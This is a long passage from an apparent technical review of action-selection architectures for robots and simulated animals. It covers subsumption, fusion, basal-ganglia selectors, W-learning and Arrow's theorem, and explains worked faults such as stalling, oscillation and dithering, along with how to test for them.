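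Tyrrell had wanted a search of that kind. He used a lot of computing time on genetic algorithms, which improve a set of values by repeated variation and selection. He gave up because the scores were too noisy and some mechanisms had several hundred interdependent parameters. The comparison is therefore partly unfair, because Edmund got an automatic search and the network didn't. But this difference also partly supports Bryson's point, since six thresholds are few enough to search at random. Letting the animal learn the weights would avoid tuning them by hand, but someone would have to choose a reward.

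The worlds with scarce food are probably the fairest part of the comparison, because Bryson describes no further tuning for them. But she chose which condition to change, and a different change might have favoured the network, as altering the actions did.

The choice of score also matters. Counting matings makes sense for a study of animals, but it ranks a short life with two matings above a long one with none. The version of Edmund that only chased mates would have scored very badly on a measure of survival. Cañamero, Avila-Garcia and Hafner used several measures in *First experiments relating behavior selection architectures to environmental complexity*, which compared four architectures in worlds of varying complexity and reported viability, life span and overall quality of life. An engineer with a delivery robot is unlikely to find a weighting of these measures that matches the cost of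 a late parcel or a damaged door.

Both contests also used the same simulator, in which the animal has almost no social life and only one male needs a controller. Ho, Avila-Garcia and Nehaniv (2005), in *Assessing the performance of different behavior selection architectures*, compared fixed thresholds, winner-take-all and voting in a large virtual environment instead, and found advantages and drawbacks in each. The voting agents' survival was notably sensitive to the balance of rates in their environment, which fits the fused network's heavy losses when Bryson cut the food supply.

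### A selector copied from the brain

Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999) instead asked how animals' brains solve the problem. In *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, they argue that the vertebrate brain is layered much like a subsumption robot. A rat without a cerebral cortex, for example, still looks for food, shivers when cold and fights when attacked, though clumsily. But they think layers overriding one another are only part of the answer. They see the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain, as a specialised switch that settles conflicts between systems all over the brain, and suggest that robots with layered controllers might benefit from a similar part.

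Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, tested a model of this switch that Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave had developed. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each action has a score, called its salience, which depends on the robot's needs and on what it senses.
2. The output of the model normally holds back every action.
3. The action with the highest salience cancels the signal that holds it back, while a more general signal strengthens the hold on the others.
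4. A second circuit adjusts this general signal to the number of competing actions, so that a long list of candidates doesn't block them all.
5. A feedback loop raises the salience of the chosen action.

The feedback makes the robot persist in its current action. Suppose it adds 0.2 to that action's salience, and grooming has a salience of 0.5 before any feedback. A robot that is eating will carry on until its salience for eating, also before feedback, falls below 0.3, while one that is grooming won't start to eat until that salience rises above 0.7. Between those values the robot continues what it is doing, so predicting its next move requires knowing its current action as well as its needs and sensor readings.

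Girard and colleagues put the model in a small Lego robot, on a floor where dark patches supplied food and bright patches let the robot turn the food into usable energy. It could last less than nine minutes without both. They compared it with a plain winner-take-all rule that used the same saliences without the feedback. Both controllers kept the robot going for at least an hour in every run (nine for the model, ten for the plain rule). In further experiments that added grooming or resting as an action, the model dithered less and saved more energy.

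This is useful evidence for persistence but not for the rest of the model, because the team didn't give the winner-take-all rule any persistence. With a fixed bonus for the current action, which takes one line of code, that rule might have performed as well. The experiment also doesn't compare overriding with fusing. The original model can partly release several actions and blend them, but the team switched this off so that both controllers would carry out one action at a time.

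Researchers still build on the model. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), a robot imitates a hungry rat that first keeps to the walls of an arena and later ventures out to collect food. The model has an adjustable level of simulated dopamine, a brain chemical that here affects how sharply the winning action stands out from the others. A selector matters most when two actions both have strong support. According to *Brain-inspired biomimetic robot control*, a 2024 review, an earlier robot of Prescott's with such a model had difficulty in those situations, though it chose well in most cases.

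### Making the choice

The choice between overriding and fusing is unlikely to determine by itself how well a robot does. With normal food, the two best controllers in the simulator performed within about 20 per cent of each other in every world, and neither did better in all of them. Within the fused network, mild penalties on preparatory actions made the difference between no matings and eight.

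It therefore makes sense to consider the kind of conflict first. Headings and speeds come in degrees, and a second-best heading for one behaviour is often fine for another, so fusion can often find a compromise. Eating and grooming exclude each other, and for such conflicts a priority list with interruptions is easier to build and tune. Many real robots face both kinds of conflict and can use both methods, as Edmund did. If the robot switches actions too often, a bonus for the current action is worth trying before a new architecture.

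The choice also depends on how many trials the engineer can run. Bryson could test six thresholds with thousands of simulated lives, but few teams could run a real robot that often. A fused controller with dozens of interdependent weights is a poor choice for a team that can run it only 50 times, unless most of the weights can stay at simple values. Teams should also test either scheme with supplies, distances or traffic well outside the tuning range, because the fused network's weakness with scarce food didn't show up in the standard world.

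These contests also suggest that a list of an agent's needs is poor evidence of what it will do. Every version of the fused network had the same reasons to eat, hide, sleep and mate. Without the penalties, the animal walked about until it died, although someone who read only that list would have expected it to look for mates when it was safe and well fed.

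## Testing for faults that no single behaviour has

The fault in Tyrrell's first network came from how the nodes were combined, since each node did what he had designed it to do. Testing each behaviour separately won't reveal a fault like this. Robots can have several other faults of this kind. Two behaviours can cancel each other out and leave the robot short of its goal. Corrections that take effect too late can make it swing from side to side. It can travel back and forth between two goals and achieve neither, and a change to one layer can disrupt another.

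All of these faults show up in a log, as long as it records each behaviour's commands as well as the robot's movement. Wheel readings alone don't show whether a robot has stalled or arrived.

### Stalling in front of a wall

Under level 2, a sonar error sometimes gave Brooks's first robot a goal behind a wall. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* reports that the robot usually drove up to the wall and stopped, "defeated by the obstacle". The Avoid module added the pull of the goal to the push of the wall, and the push grew as the robot approached until the two nearly cancelled. Avoid then stopped sending commands because the remaining movement was too small to act on. Roboticists call such a place a *local minimum*, because the robot moves as if rolling downhill and has come to rest in a hollow.

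Whenlook freed the robot by detecting that it was idle and starting a new scan, which made it abandon its old goal. That is right for a goal behind a solid wall, but the robot would also abandon a goal it could have reached by going round a corner. If the sonars made the same error again, the log would show a repeating pattern of scan, approach and stop.

A check for idleness also misses a similar fault, in which the robot repeatedly retreats and advances. Brooks's 1985 memo sets the thresholds at 1.0 for Avoid and 3.0 for Runaway. If the goal pulls with a strength of 3, the robot stops when the wall's push reaches about 2, which is too weak to trigger Runaway. If the goal pulls with a strength of 5, the robot stops when the push reaches about 4, which is above Runaway's threshold. Once Avoid's override runs out, Runaway drives the robot back, Pathplan sends it forward again, and the robot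 may never be idle long enough for Whenlook to act.

An engineer can catch both faults by checking whether the robot has got any closer to its goal in, say, the last minute. This will raise some false alarms, because a robot leaving a dead end has to move away from its goal for a while. The check fits Gat's argument that, since no one can write low-level routines that never fail on a real robot, each one should at least detect its own failures and let another part of the controller respond. In Brooks's robot, Pathplan would be the natural place for the check, because it already tracks the distance to the goal.

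Koren and Borenstein ran into the same kind of trap, which a U-shaped obstacle can cause, with CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot that they steered by adding forces. They gave up on rules of thumb for escaping because these tend to produce roundabout routes. Instead, the controller monitored the robot's path and called a route planner when it detected a trap. Other engineers add an imaginary hill where the robot has stalled to push it out, but the hill also changes the total force nearby and can create a new balance point.

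Doorways cause a similar failure when the controller adds the forces from separate obstacles. Suppose a robot is one metre in front of an opening, with a post half a metre to either side, and each post repels it with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The sideways forces cancel, but the backward ones add up to 1.43 times the force from a single post one metre straight ahead. An open doorway can therefore repel the robot more strongly than an obstacle in its path, and whether the robot goes through depends on how strongly the goal attracts it.

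### Swinging from wall to wall

Stalls can show up in a simple simulation, but oscillation often doesn't, because it depends on how long the robot takes to respond. Koren and Borenstein therefore used the real robot, CARMEL, but switched off its sonars and entered the obstacles into its map by hand. Every run had the same obstacles and no sensor noise, but kept the robot's actual weight and steering delays.

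Their analysis treats the robot and the wall as one system. For a robot driving almost parallel to a wall, the motion is stable if

*NV*(*τ* + *T*) < 1

*V* is the robot's speed, *τ* is roughly the time the steering takes to respond, and *T* is the time between updates of the command. Together, these three give the distance the robot covers before a correction takes effect. *N* is how much the commanded direction changes per metre the robot moves towards or away from the wall. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, with a steering time of 0.3 seconds and an update every 0.065 seconds, CARMEL covered about 29 centimetres before a correction took effect.

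In a corridor, both walls push, and the condition for an inverse-square force becomes

*L*³ > 4*W*²*V*(*τ* + *T*)*f*

Here *W* is the robot's width and *f* is the strength of the obstacles' push relative to the goal's pull. Working through the forces shows that *L* is the distance from the middle of the corridor to either wall. With *f* at 0.8, as in the experiments, and *W* at 0.8 metres, the diameter of CARMEL's ring of sensors, the corridor has to be about 1.7 metres wide. CARMEL adjusted smoothly when one wall of a wide corridor jutted out, but the same step in a narrow corridor set off swings that ended in a collision.

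At 0.4 metres a second, the limit would be about 1.3 metres, and at 0.1 metres a second it would be 0.84 metres, barely wider than the robot. Koren and Borenstein complained that other researchers either worked in simulation or drove their robots too slowly to notice the problem.

In a log, the commanded heading swings from side to side at regular intervals, the actual heading follows a little later, and the swings don't die away. Making the robot steer less sharply towards the commanded heading doesn't change the limit, because that setting cancels out of the stability condition. Weakening the obstacles' push would help in the corridor, but Koren and Borenstein had chosen 0.8 because at that value CARMEL only just avoided a small obstacle when approaching it head-on at full speed. So in a corridor narrower than 1.7 metres, no value of *f* would both keep the robot steady and let it avoid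 that obstacle at full speed.

The same fault appeared beside a single wall when the goal lay behind it, only 20 degrees off the perpendicular. Little of the goal's pull then acts along the wall, so a small change in the wall's push changes the commanded direction a lot. With the corridor settings, *NV*(*τ* + *T*) is about 2.2, more than twice the limit, and a break in the wall did make CARMEL start oscillating.

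The simplest repair is slowing down in tight spaces. Koren and Borenstein instead replaced force fields with a method they called the vector field histogram. They report that it gave smooth motion with the same hardware and update time.

### Dithering between food and water

A robot can also switch goals too often. *Related work*, a chapter of Humphrys's thesis on choosing between conflicting goals, retells an example from the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. An animal is hungry and thirsty, with food only in the north and water only in the south. It walks north and eats a little. Thirst is then its most urgent need, so it sets off south, and it is starving by the time it arrives.

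Suppose hunger and thirst each rise by one point a minute, a minute of eating or drinking takes ten points off, the walk takes 30 minutes, and the animal reviews its choice every minute.

| Minute | Event | Hunger | Thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts at the food | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | Has eaten for one minute and leaves | 50 | 56 |
| 31 | Reaches the water | 80 | 86 |
| 32 | Has drunk for one minute and leaves | 81 | 76 |
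| 62 | Reaches the food | 111 | 106 |
| 63 | Has eaten for one minute and leaves | 101 | 107 |

Both needs have roughly doubled in an hour, even though the animal always acted on the more urgent one. It would have to spend nearly seven minutes at each place to stop them from rising.

One fix is to give each behaviour a minimum time in control. If that time is counted from when the behaviour takes over, it has to cover the walk to the water as well as the drinking, so the minimum here is about 37 minutes. That would be far too long if the water were five minutes away, and the designer would have to let predators interrupt the behaviour.

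Persistence is more flexible. Animal behaviour researchers have usually explained it by positive feedback, in which feeding strengthens the tendency to feed, and Girard and colleagues' Lego robot used such feedback. With a fixed bonus for the current need, the animal could still leave early if another need became extreme. The bonus would have to be about 37 points here, but the right size depends on the length of the walk.

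Humphrys prefers a third repair, in which a behaviour's priority rises as its goal gets nearer. He agrees with an earlier researcher, Sahota, that the real mistake is to choose by urgency alone and ignore what the animal can do about each need from where it stands. In his method, W-learning, each behaviour learns how much reward it can expect to lose if another behaviour controls the animal instead. Suppose a reward loses a fixed share of its value with each step of delay, so that a reward of 1 is worth *γ* one step later and *γ*² two steps later. If the water is within reach, the drinking behaviour loses 1 - *γ* by missing a turn. If the water is one step further away, it loses *γ* - *γ*², which is less.

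For the animal in the table, this rule multiplies each need by *γ* once for every minute of walking. With *γ* at 0.95, thirst counts for 21 per cent of its value while the animal is at the food, so the animal eats until its hunger is very low. It settles into a cycle where neither need rises much above 77. With *γ* at 0.99, thirst counts for 74 per cent, so the animal leaves much sooner, and each need climbs to about 171 before the animal deals with it. The repair works, but predicting whether the animal survives requires knowing *γ*.

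Humphrys also argues that control should switch only for a reason present in the current situation. This makes prediction easier than a timer would, because the observer doesn't need to know when the current behaviour took over. His approach assumes that a need falls as the animal satisfies it, or at least that the neglected needs rise. Otherwise, a behaviour whose reward never runs out could keep control indefinitely.

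Dithering appears in a log as a large number of switches per completed goal. In the table, the animal walks for 30 of every 31 minutes. Counting switches alone would be misleading, because an animal also switches when it takes a useful opportunity, such as drinking at a puddle on its way to food.

Too much persistence has the opposite effect, and a minor behaviour may never get a turn. In one of Humphrys's examples, an animal cleans itself only when it is very dirty and not at all hungry. If food were so scarce that the animal was always hungry, it would never clean itself, even though the cleaning behaviour kept requesting control. The log would contain many requests from that behaviour and no wins, as it would for Runaway under the 20-second override.

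### When a repair in one layer breaks another

Hartley and Pipitone complain that small changes can require redesigning the whole controller. For example, if three layers all send wheel speeds directly to the motors, fitting larger wheels makes all three drive the robot too fast. If the upper two instead sent a desired heading and speed to the lowest layer, the engineer would need to correct only the lowest layer.

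This coupling doesn't show up in a single log. The engineer has to record the sensor readings from a run, change a module, feed the same readings to the new version, and compare which command wins at each moment. If changing the stair module alters the winner when the robot is nowhere near stairs, the modules are coupled in some way. The comparison is valid only up to the first command that differs, because after that the robot would have moved differently and sensed different things.

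Brooks proposed reducing the direct connections between behaviours and letting them "communicate through the world", so that one behaviour responds to the visible results of another. In the passage Gat quotes, Hartley and Pipitone report that this seldom helped, because very similar situations could call for different actions. For example, a robot standing over a cup might have just found it or just put it down. They also found that deciding which of two behaviours was higher was sometimes "completely artificial". When two behaviours have no natural order, a fixed override will be wrong in some situations, whichever one takes priority.

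Gat prefers to fix this by having the upper layers advise the lower ones, as they did in the robots Tooth and Rocky III. Ivlev, Gat and colleagues (1994) describe the research behind such robots at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. A rover on another planet is too far away for an operator to steer directly, and a small one can power only a small computer. Tooth measured 30 by 20 centimetres and had two simple processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Rocky III did a similar job outdoors.

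Both robots ran "many dozens of trials without failing", according to Gat, a far better record than Herbert's. This is weak evidence that advice works better than overriding, because Herbert's task was harder. Herbert had to find its cans with a vision system that used projected light, and its longer chain of steps could explain much of the gap. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, only 35 per cent of runs succeed, whatever the architecture. Gat also doesn't give the exact number of trials, and even 60 faultless runs would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent. A fair test would require programming the same robot for the same task in both ways.

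Tooth and Rocky III also had a serious limitation, which was that giving them a new task meant rewriting their control program. Jonathan Connell, who developed Herbert, was one of several researchers who arrived at a three-layer design around 1991. In his version, SSS, a middle subsumption layer connected fast feedback loops to a slow planner. He evidently still thought subsumption was useful, but he no longer used it for the whole controller.

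### An order for the tests

It makes sense to test each layer alone first, as Brooks did when he debugged level 0 before adding level 1. An upper layer usually can't drive the robot by itself, so the engineer can feed it recorded messages and check what it sends. These tests also provide a baseline, such as how quickly a robot with only level 0 backs away from an approaching person.

The engineer should next test each pair of behaviours (eight behaviours make 28 pairs) by putting the robot where the two disagree, for instance in front of a wall with the goal behind it. The engineer should also repeat the earlier tests with the new layer running, since it may block a response that used to work.

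Some faults appear only when three modules interact. In the memo's version of level 2, Straighten could block Collide's halt signal while Runaway started the robot rolling, and no test of two modules would show this. Eight behaviours make 56 groups of three, so it takes fewer tests to run the full robot eight times, removing a different behaviour each time. If removing Whenlook turned a short pause into a permanent one, the engineer would know that Whenlook had been hiding a stall. If removing a behaviour changes nothing, it may be useless, or another behaviour may be doing the same work, as Avoid did for Runaway. Removing both behaviours at once will distinguish the two cases.

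Delays need their own tests because a robot can pass every other test with almost no margin for further delay. By Koren and Borenstein's condition, CARMEL would remain stable at full speed in a corridor two metres wide if its update time rose from the normal 0.065 seconds to about 0.31 seconds. If an engineer added a camera module that ran on the same computer and slowed the updates to 0.4 seconds, the robot could start to swing from wall to wall, even if the new module never sent a command. A heavier load has a similar effect because the steering takes longer to respond. In a subsumption network, the engineer should also vary the order in which messages arrive, since two suppressing wires on one input have no fixed priority.

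Whole missions come last because they take longest and a failure in one is hardest to trace. They are still necessary because only letting the robot move on its own reveals which situations it gets into. Missions should also include conditions that the designer didn't have in mind, like the food shortage that exposed the weakness of Tyrrell's fused network.

### Running the modules forward in imagination

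Missions are slow, so it would help to find out where the modules will take the robot without driving it there. Chalfant (1994), in *Planning in Subsumption Architectures*, proposed a way for a robot to do this for itself. He pairs a behaviour with a *predictor*, which estimates what the robot's sensors will read after the behaviour has done its work. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A behaviour wins control, and its predictor produces a set of imagined sensor readings for the moment when it finishes.
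2. The imagined readings trigger behaviours in the same way as real ones would.
3. The usual arbitration picks a winner, but no command goes to the motors.
4. The winner's predictor produces the next set of readings, and the cycle repeats.

For step 3, Chalfant had to change the architecture. An ordinary subsumption network selects the winning behaviour only when commands meet on the wires, so he moved arbitration to before the behaviours send their commands.

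He illustrates the idea with a robot in a maze. While it drives down the first corridor, the corridor-following predictor uses the corridor's known length to simulate the sensor readings at the next crossing. These simulated readings trigger the turning behaviour, whose map rates a right turn best and going straight on second best. The robot works out later turns only as it approaches them, to avoid computing plans it may have to drop. At the second crossing, it turns left as planned and finds the way blocked by an obstacle it couldn't have sensed earlier. It marks the plan as worthless, goes back and takes the longer route.

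This is a worked example, not a trial on a robot, and its prediction fails because the map was wrong. Chalfant also acknowledges that errors build up with each cycle. If each prediction has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60 per cent.

The method can also miss the faults this section describes, because Chalfant gives no predictors to low-level behaviours such as obstacle avoidance. He counts on them to keep the robot out of abnormal states, "such as being stuck in a corner". But Brooks's robot stalled because of how obstacle avoidance combined with a goal. A forward run that assumes the low-level behaviours always work would wrongly predict that the robot reaches the goal behind the wall.

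Chalfant also compares subsumption to neural networks without internal loops, which he says cannot oscillate, but a robot can oscillate even if its controller has no such loop. Adding up CARMEL's forces requires no loop, but each movement changed the robot's distance from the wall and therefore the next command. A forward run has to include the robot's motion and delays to predict this oscillation.

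An engineer can avoid both problems by running the actual modules, including reflexes, in a simulator that imitates the robot's body and sensors. Brooks's simulator added errors of up to 5 per cent to every turn and movement and let sonar beams bounce off several walls. He warned in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* that a less realistic simulator leads to "incorrect control algorithms". If the simulator also included realistic steering delays, an engineer could start the simulated robot from hundreds of positions and mark on a floor plan where it reaches its goal, stalls or begins to swing. Moving a cupboard could change the result, so the engineer would have to repeat the runs for each new layout.

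## Asking whether the combination has a single objective

A robot's *objective* is a single function that the whole robot tends to increase, such as closeness to the goal minus a penalty for being near obstacles. An engineer who found this function could recalculate it for each new floor plan and look for its high points, instead of repeating the simulated runs. Each behaviour may have an objective, but whether the whole robot has one depends on how the controller combines the behaviours.

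### Forces with fixed weights

The simplest case works perfectly. Suppose each behaviour has its own function *U* of the robot's position and commands a movement in the direction in which *U* rises fastest, with a strength equal to the slope. Mathematicians call this arrow the *gradient* of *U* and write it ∇*U*. For a goal-seeking behaviour, *U* might be minus the distance to the goal. If the controller multiplies the arrows by fixed weights and adds them, the result is

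Σ *w*ᵢ∇*U*ᵢ = ∇(Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ)

The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so the combined command points in the direction that most steeply increases the weighted sum of the behaviours' functions. A robot that follows it increases that sum until it reaches a point where the slope is zero.

A robot with a single objective can still fail to reach its goal. When Brooks's robot stopped in front of a wall, it was roughly at a local maximum of the combined function, where every neighbouring position was worse but the far side of the wall was better. The result also requires the robot to move in the direction of the command. CARMEL's steering lagged behind its commands, so it could swing past a maximum instead of settling there.

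### Weights that change with position

Suppose a "go north" behaviour has a weight of 1 everywhere, and a "go east" behaviour has a weight of *y*, the robot's distance north of its starting point. The combined command is (*y*, 1), meaning *y* units east and 1 unit north. We can then go anticlockwise around a one-metre square and add up how strongly the command pushes along each side.

| Side of the square | Command along this side | Contribution |
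|---|---|---|
| East, with *y* = 0 | No eastward push | 0 |
| North | A push of 1 in the direction of travel | +1 |
| West, with *y* = 1 | An eastward push of 1, against the direction of travel | -1 |
| South | A northward push of 1, against the direction of travel | -1 |

The total is -1. If the commands were the slopes of a hill, it would be the height gained on a round trip, which has to be 0. So the combined command is not the gradient of any function, although "go east" and "go north" are each the gradient of an obvious one.

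Every command includes a northward push, so this robot's distance north always increases, and by the usual definition that still counts as an objective. But the engineer can no longer find the objective by taking a weighted sum of the behaviours' functions.

Other weights leave no objective of this kind. Suppose the robot also has "go west" and "go south" behaviours, and the weights depend on its position so that the combined command is (*y*, -*x*), where *x* and *y* are its distances east and north of the starting point. This command is always at right angles to the line from the starting point to the robot, so once the robot is away from that point it circles clockwise forever. No function of position can keep rising along the circle, because it must have the same value each time the robot returns to the same place. A reward that also depended on the robot's actions could fit the circling,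 but some reward of that kind fits any behaviour.

A behaviour's weight can vary and the weighted command will still be a gradient if the weight depends only on the value of the behaviour's own function *U*, because *g*(*U*)∇*U* is the gradient of another function of *U*. With a single obstacle, Kaminka's rule of doubling the weight on avoidance near the obstacle meets this condition. The rule also halves the weight on goal seeking, which violates the condition because that weight then depends on the distance to the obstacle instead of the distance to the goal.

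### Rankings that go in a circle

Some controllers use only each behaviour's order of preference, not the strength of its preferences. The combined preferences can then be inconsistent even at a single moment. Suppose a post stands straight ahead of the robot, and three behaviours rank its options as follows:

| Behaviour | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow route | Left | Straight | Right |
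| Seek goal | Straight | Right | Left |
| Avoid obstacles | Right | Left | Straight |

Two of the three behaviours rank left above straight, two rank straight above right, and two rank right above left. No scoring function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score left higher than itself.

If the controller compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair it compares first. It chooses right if it starts with left against straight, and left if it starts with straight against right. If it starts with right against left, it chooses straight and the robot hits the post.

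The cycle arises partly because of the post. On open ground, a behaviour usually ranks headings lower the further they are from its best one, on either side. If an odd number of behaviours all rank headings this way, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. In front of a post, obstacle avoidance breaks this pattern because it ranks both swerves above the heading between them. A robot that uses majority voting can therefore have consistent preferences in an empty hall but inconsistent ones once a post is added.

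### Arrow's theorem for behaviours

No way of counting rankings solves the problem in general, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for elections in 1950. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states the theorem for three or more alternatives. Any voting rule that respects unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant alternatives and always produces a consistent ranking must give one voter all the power. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) traces the impossibility to cycles among the issues to be decided, and shows in a more general setting that a condition about such cycles is necessary and sufficient for it.

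In 2006 Bhat, Isbell and Mateas applied Arrow's theorem to *modular reinforcement learning*, in which each behaviour learns from its own numerical rewards how good each action is, and an arbiter combines the scores. No arbitration rule can meet all five of the paper's conditions when the robot has three or more actions. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) lists these conditions.

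| Condition | What it requires | A design that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works with any set of behaviours | Take majority votes, but allow only behaviours that like headings less the further they are from the best one |
| Unanimity | If every behaviour prefers an action, the robot takes it | Probably none that anyone would want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The preference between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available | Give each action points for its place in each ranking |
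| Scale invariance | Multiplying one behaviour's scores by a positive number changes nothing | Add the raw scores |
| Non-dictatorship | No behaviour gets its way all the time | Let one behaviour, or an arbiter with its own reward, make every choice |

A designer who wants a predictable robot should probably give up scale invariance or non-dictatorship. DAMN lacks scale invariance because its arbiter adds weighted votes. The designer then has to make the scores comparable, but the total ranks the actions consistently.

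Bhat, Isbell and Mateas preferred to give up non-dictatorship. They proposed a "benevolent dictator", an arbiter that decides which behaviour to obey. Simpkins and Isbell built one called Arbi-Q, which learns from a separate reward that represents the robot's overall goal. Anyone who wants to know what the robot will pursue can start from that reward, which is in one place in the code.

Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf-avoiding behaviour's rewards by ten, a controller that added up the behaviours' scores settled at a lower level of performance, while Arbi-Q did as well as before. The test is a little unfair to the adding controller, because Arbi-Q's reward was the same measure that the researchers used to judge both controllers. The adding controller saw only the behaviours' rewards, which now gave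 avoiding the wolf ten times as much weight, and it acted on that weighting. Still, someone who combines behaviours from different programmers could easily mismatch the reward scales in this way, and Arbi-Q tolerates the mistake.

Arbi-Q has its own drawbacks. Someone has to write the overall reward, and the arbiter can only choose an action that some behaviour ranks first, so it never finds a compromise. The arbiter may also need access to the whole state of the world. In the rabbit's grid, that would mean a table of 31,250 entries, compared with 62,500 for a single program that learns the whole task.

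People who train AI models on human preferences run into the same conditions. They often fit a single reward to several people's comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' rewards. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), this gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the fitted ranking of two answers depends on the other comparisons in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a worse failure, proved by Ge and colleagues in 2024. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of the options' features, the system can end up with a single objective that ranks two options in the opposite order to the one everybody prefers.

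### Putting scores on the same scale

An engineer might try to make scores comparable by rescaling each behaviour's scores to run from 0 to 1. But Rosenblatt pointed out that if a behaviour rates one option only slightly above another, rescaling gives them scores of 1 and 0, as though the choice mattered enormously. D\* rescaled its route costs in much the same way on the Navlab.

Stretching also makes the choice depend on options that no behaviour scores highly. Suppose behaviour A has a weight of 0.6 and scores left at 0.51 and right at 0.50. Behaviour B has a weight of 0.4 and scores left at 0.1 and right at 0.9. Both score reversing at 0.

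| Option | Stretched total without reversing | Stretched total with reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Left | **0.60** | 0.64 |
| Right | 0.40 | **0.99** |
| Reverse | Not available | 0 |

When the robot cannot reverse, A's tiny preference for left counts in full and the robot goes left. Once the robot can reverse, A's scores for left and right become 1 and 0.98, and the robot goes right. Adding a reverse gear would therefore change the robot's route even if the robot never used it.

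Testing a behaviour by itself won't reveal the scale of its rewards. In Humphrys (1996), *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, a dirt-seeking behaviour that earns 0.5 for picking up dirt learns the same actions as one that earns 1. The size of the reward matters only when the behaviour competes with others. The engineer has to set the scale by deciding what trade-offs the robot should make, such as how long a detour is worth taking to avoid scratching the paintwork.

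### Rules that no single reward can express

Even when several rewards have comparable scales, an engineer has little freedom in combining them into one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a single reward can express the combined goal only if it is a linear combination of the original rewards. The result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining people's preferences.

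Several sensible rules are not linear, so in general no single reward expresses them. One is strict priority, under which no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety. With any finite weight on safety, a large enough gain in speed would make up for a small loss of safety. In one building, a very large weight might still produce the same best route as strict priority, but another building might need a larger weight.

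Another such rule is to maximise whichever total is lowest. Suppose a robot can spend all its time cleaning, all its time delivering parcels, or half its time on each. The totals are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, all three options have a sum of 1, but the lowest-total rule favours splitting the time. This rule has an objective, the lowest total, but the robot can't collect it step by step as a reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the weighted sum and the worst case as two functions for turning several totals into one number.

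### Letting the biggest loss decide

Humphrys designed W-learning so that behaviours could settle their conflicts without an overall reward. Each behaviour first learns a *Q-value* for every action in every state. This is the total reward it can expect if the robot takes that action and the behaviour controls the robot from then on, with later rewards discounted. The behaviours then compete:

1. Each behaviour proposes its best action, along with a number *W* for the current state.
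2. The robot carries out the proposal with the highest *W*.
3. Each losing behaviour works out how much it lost by not being in control, and moves its *W* towards that amount.

In symbols, a losing behaviour *i* adjusts its *W* towards

*Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ) - (*r*ᵢ + *γ* max *Q*ᵢ(*y*, *b*))

Here *x* is the state, *a*ᵢ is the action the behaviour proposed, *r*ᵢ is the reward it received instead, *y* is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available in *y*. The discount *γ* again applies once for each step of delay. The winner does not update its *W*. If it did, its *W* would fall towards zero because it had lost nothing, another behaviour would overtake it, and the competition would never settle.

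Humphrys calls this principle "minimize the worst unhappiness", where unhappiness means lost reward. He compares it with a simpler rule in which the highest Q-value wins:

| Behaviour | Q-value of action 1 | Q-value of action 2 | Loss if the other behaviour wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.1** | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | **0.9** | 0.9 |

The simpler rule picks action 1, for a total of 1.1. W-learning picks action 2, for a total of 1.9, because B has much more to lose.

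He tested several methods on a simulated house robot that cleaned up dirt, put out fires, watched strangers, kept out of the family's way and returned to its charger. The overall score gave 1 point for picking up dirt, for example, and 5 for putting out a fire.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One program that learns the whole task | 6.285 |
| Hand-written list of priorities | 8.612 |
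| W-learning, where each behaviour sees only part of the state | 13.446 |
| Switch that learns from the overall score which behaviour to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning, where *W* depends on the full state | 14.871 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | **18.212** |

In the negotiated version, behaviours calculate their losses from the Q-values they already have, instead of learning them by losing. They can do this only because they all choose from the same set of actions.

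The W-learning results still depended on the overall score, because Humphrys chose the behaviours' reward sizes with a genetic search that used this score to compare sets of sizes. He did the same for the highest-Q-value rule but not for the learned switch. The scores therefore don't show that behaviours can balance a robot's tasks without anyone specifying the balance. He also described a method that adds up the Q-values but didn't test it, so the table doesn't show whether W-learning does better than addition.

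W-learning does not maximise the sum of the behaviours' rewards. Humphrys, in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, points out that one behaviour losing 0.5 counts for more than three behaviours losing 0.3 each. Installing the same behaviour twice would double its influence in a controller that added scores, but would not increase it in W-learning. The winner can also depend on which behaviour starts in the lead, so an engineer may not be able to predict it from the Q-values alone.

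Humphrys suggests a purer version for behaviours that share the same actions. The robot looks at every action, finds the largest loss it would cause any behaviour, and takes the action for which this loss is smallest. That removes the dependence on the starting leader and allows compromise actions. However, it still doesn't give the robot a fixed objective, as the following scores show:

| Action | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Largest loss without C | Largest loss with C |
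|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | **0.4** | 0.9 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | Not available | 1.0 |

The robot takes B when C is unavailable but switches to A when C is added. No fixed scores for A and B can explain both choices. The summed Q-values are 1.5 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.5 for C, so a robot that chose the action with the highest sum would take B in both cases.

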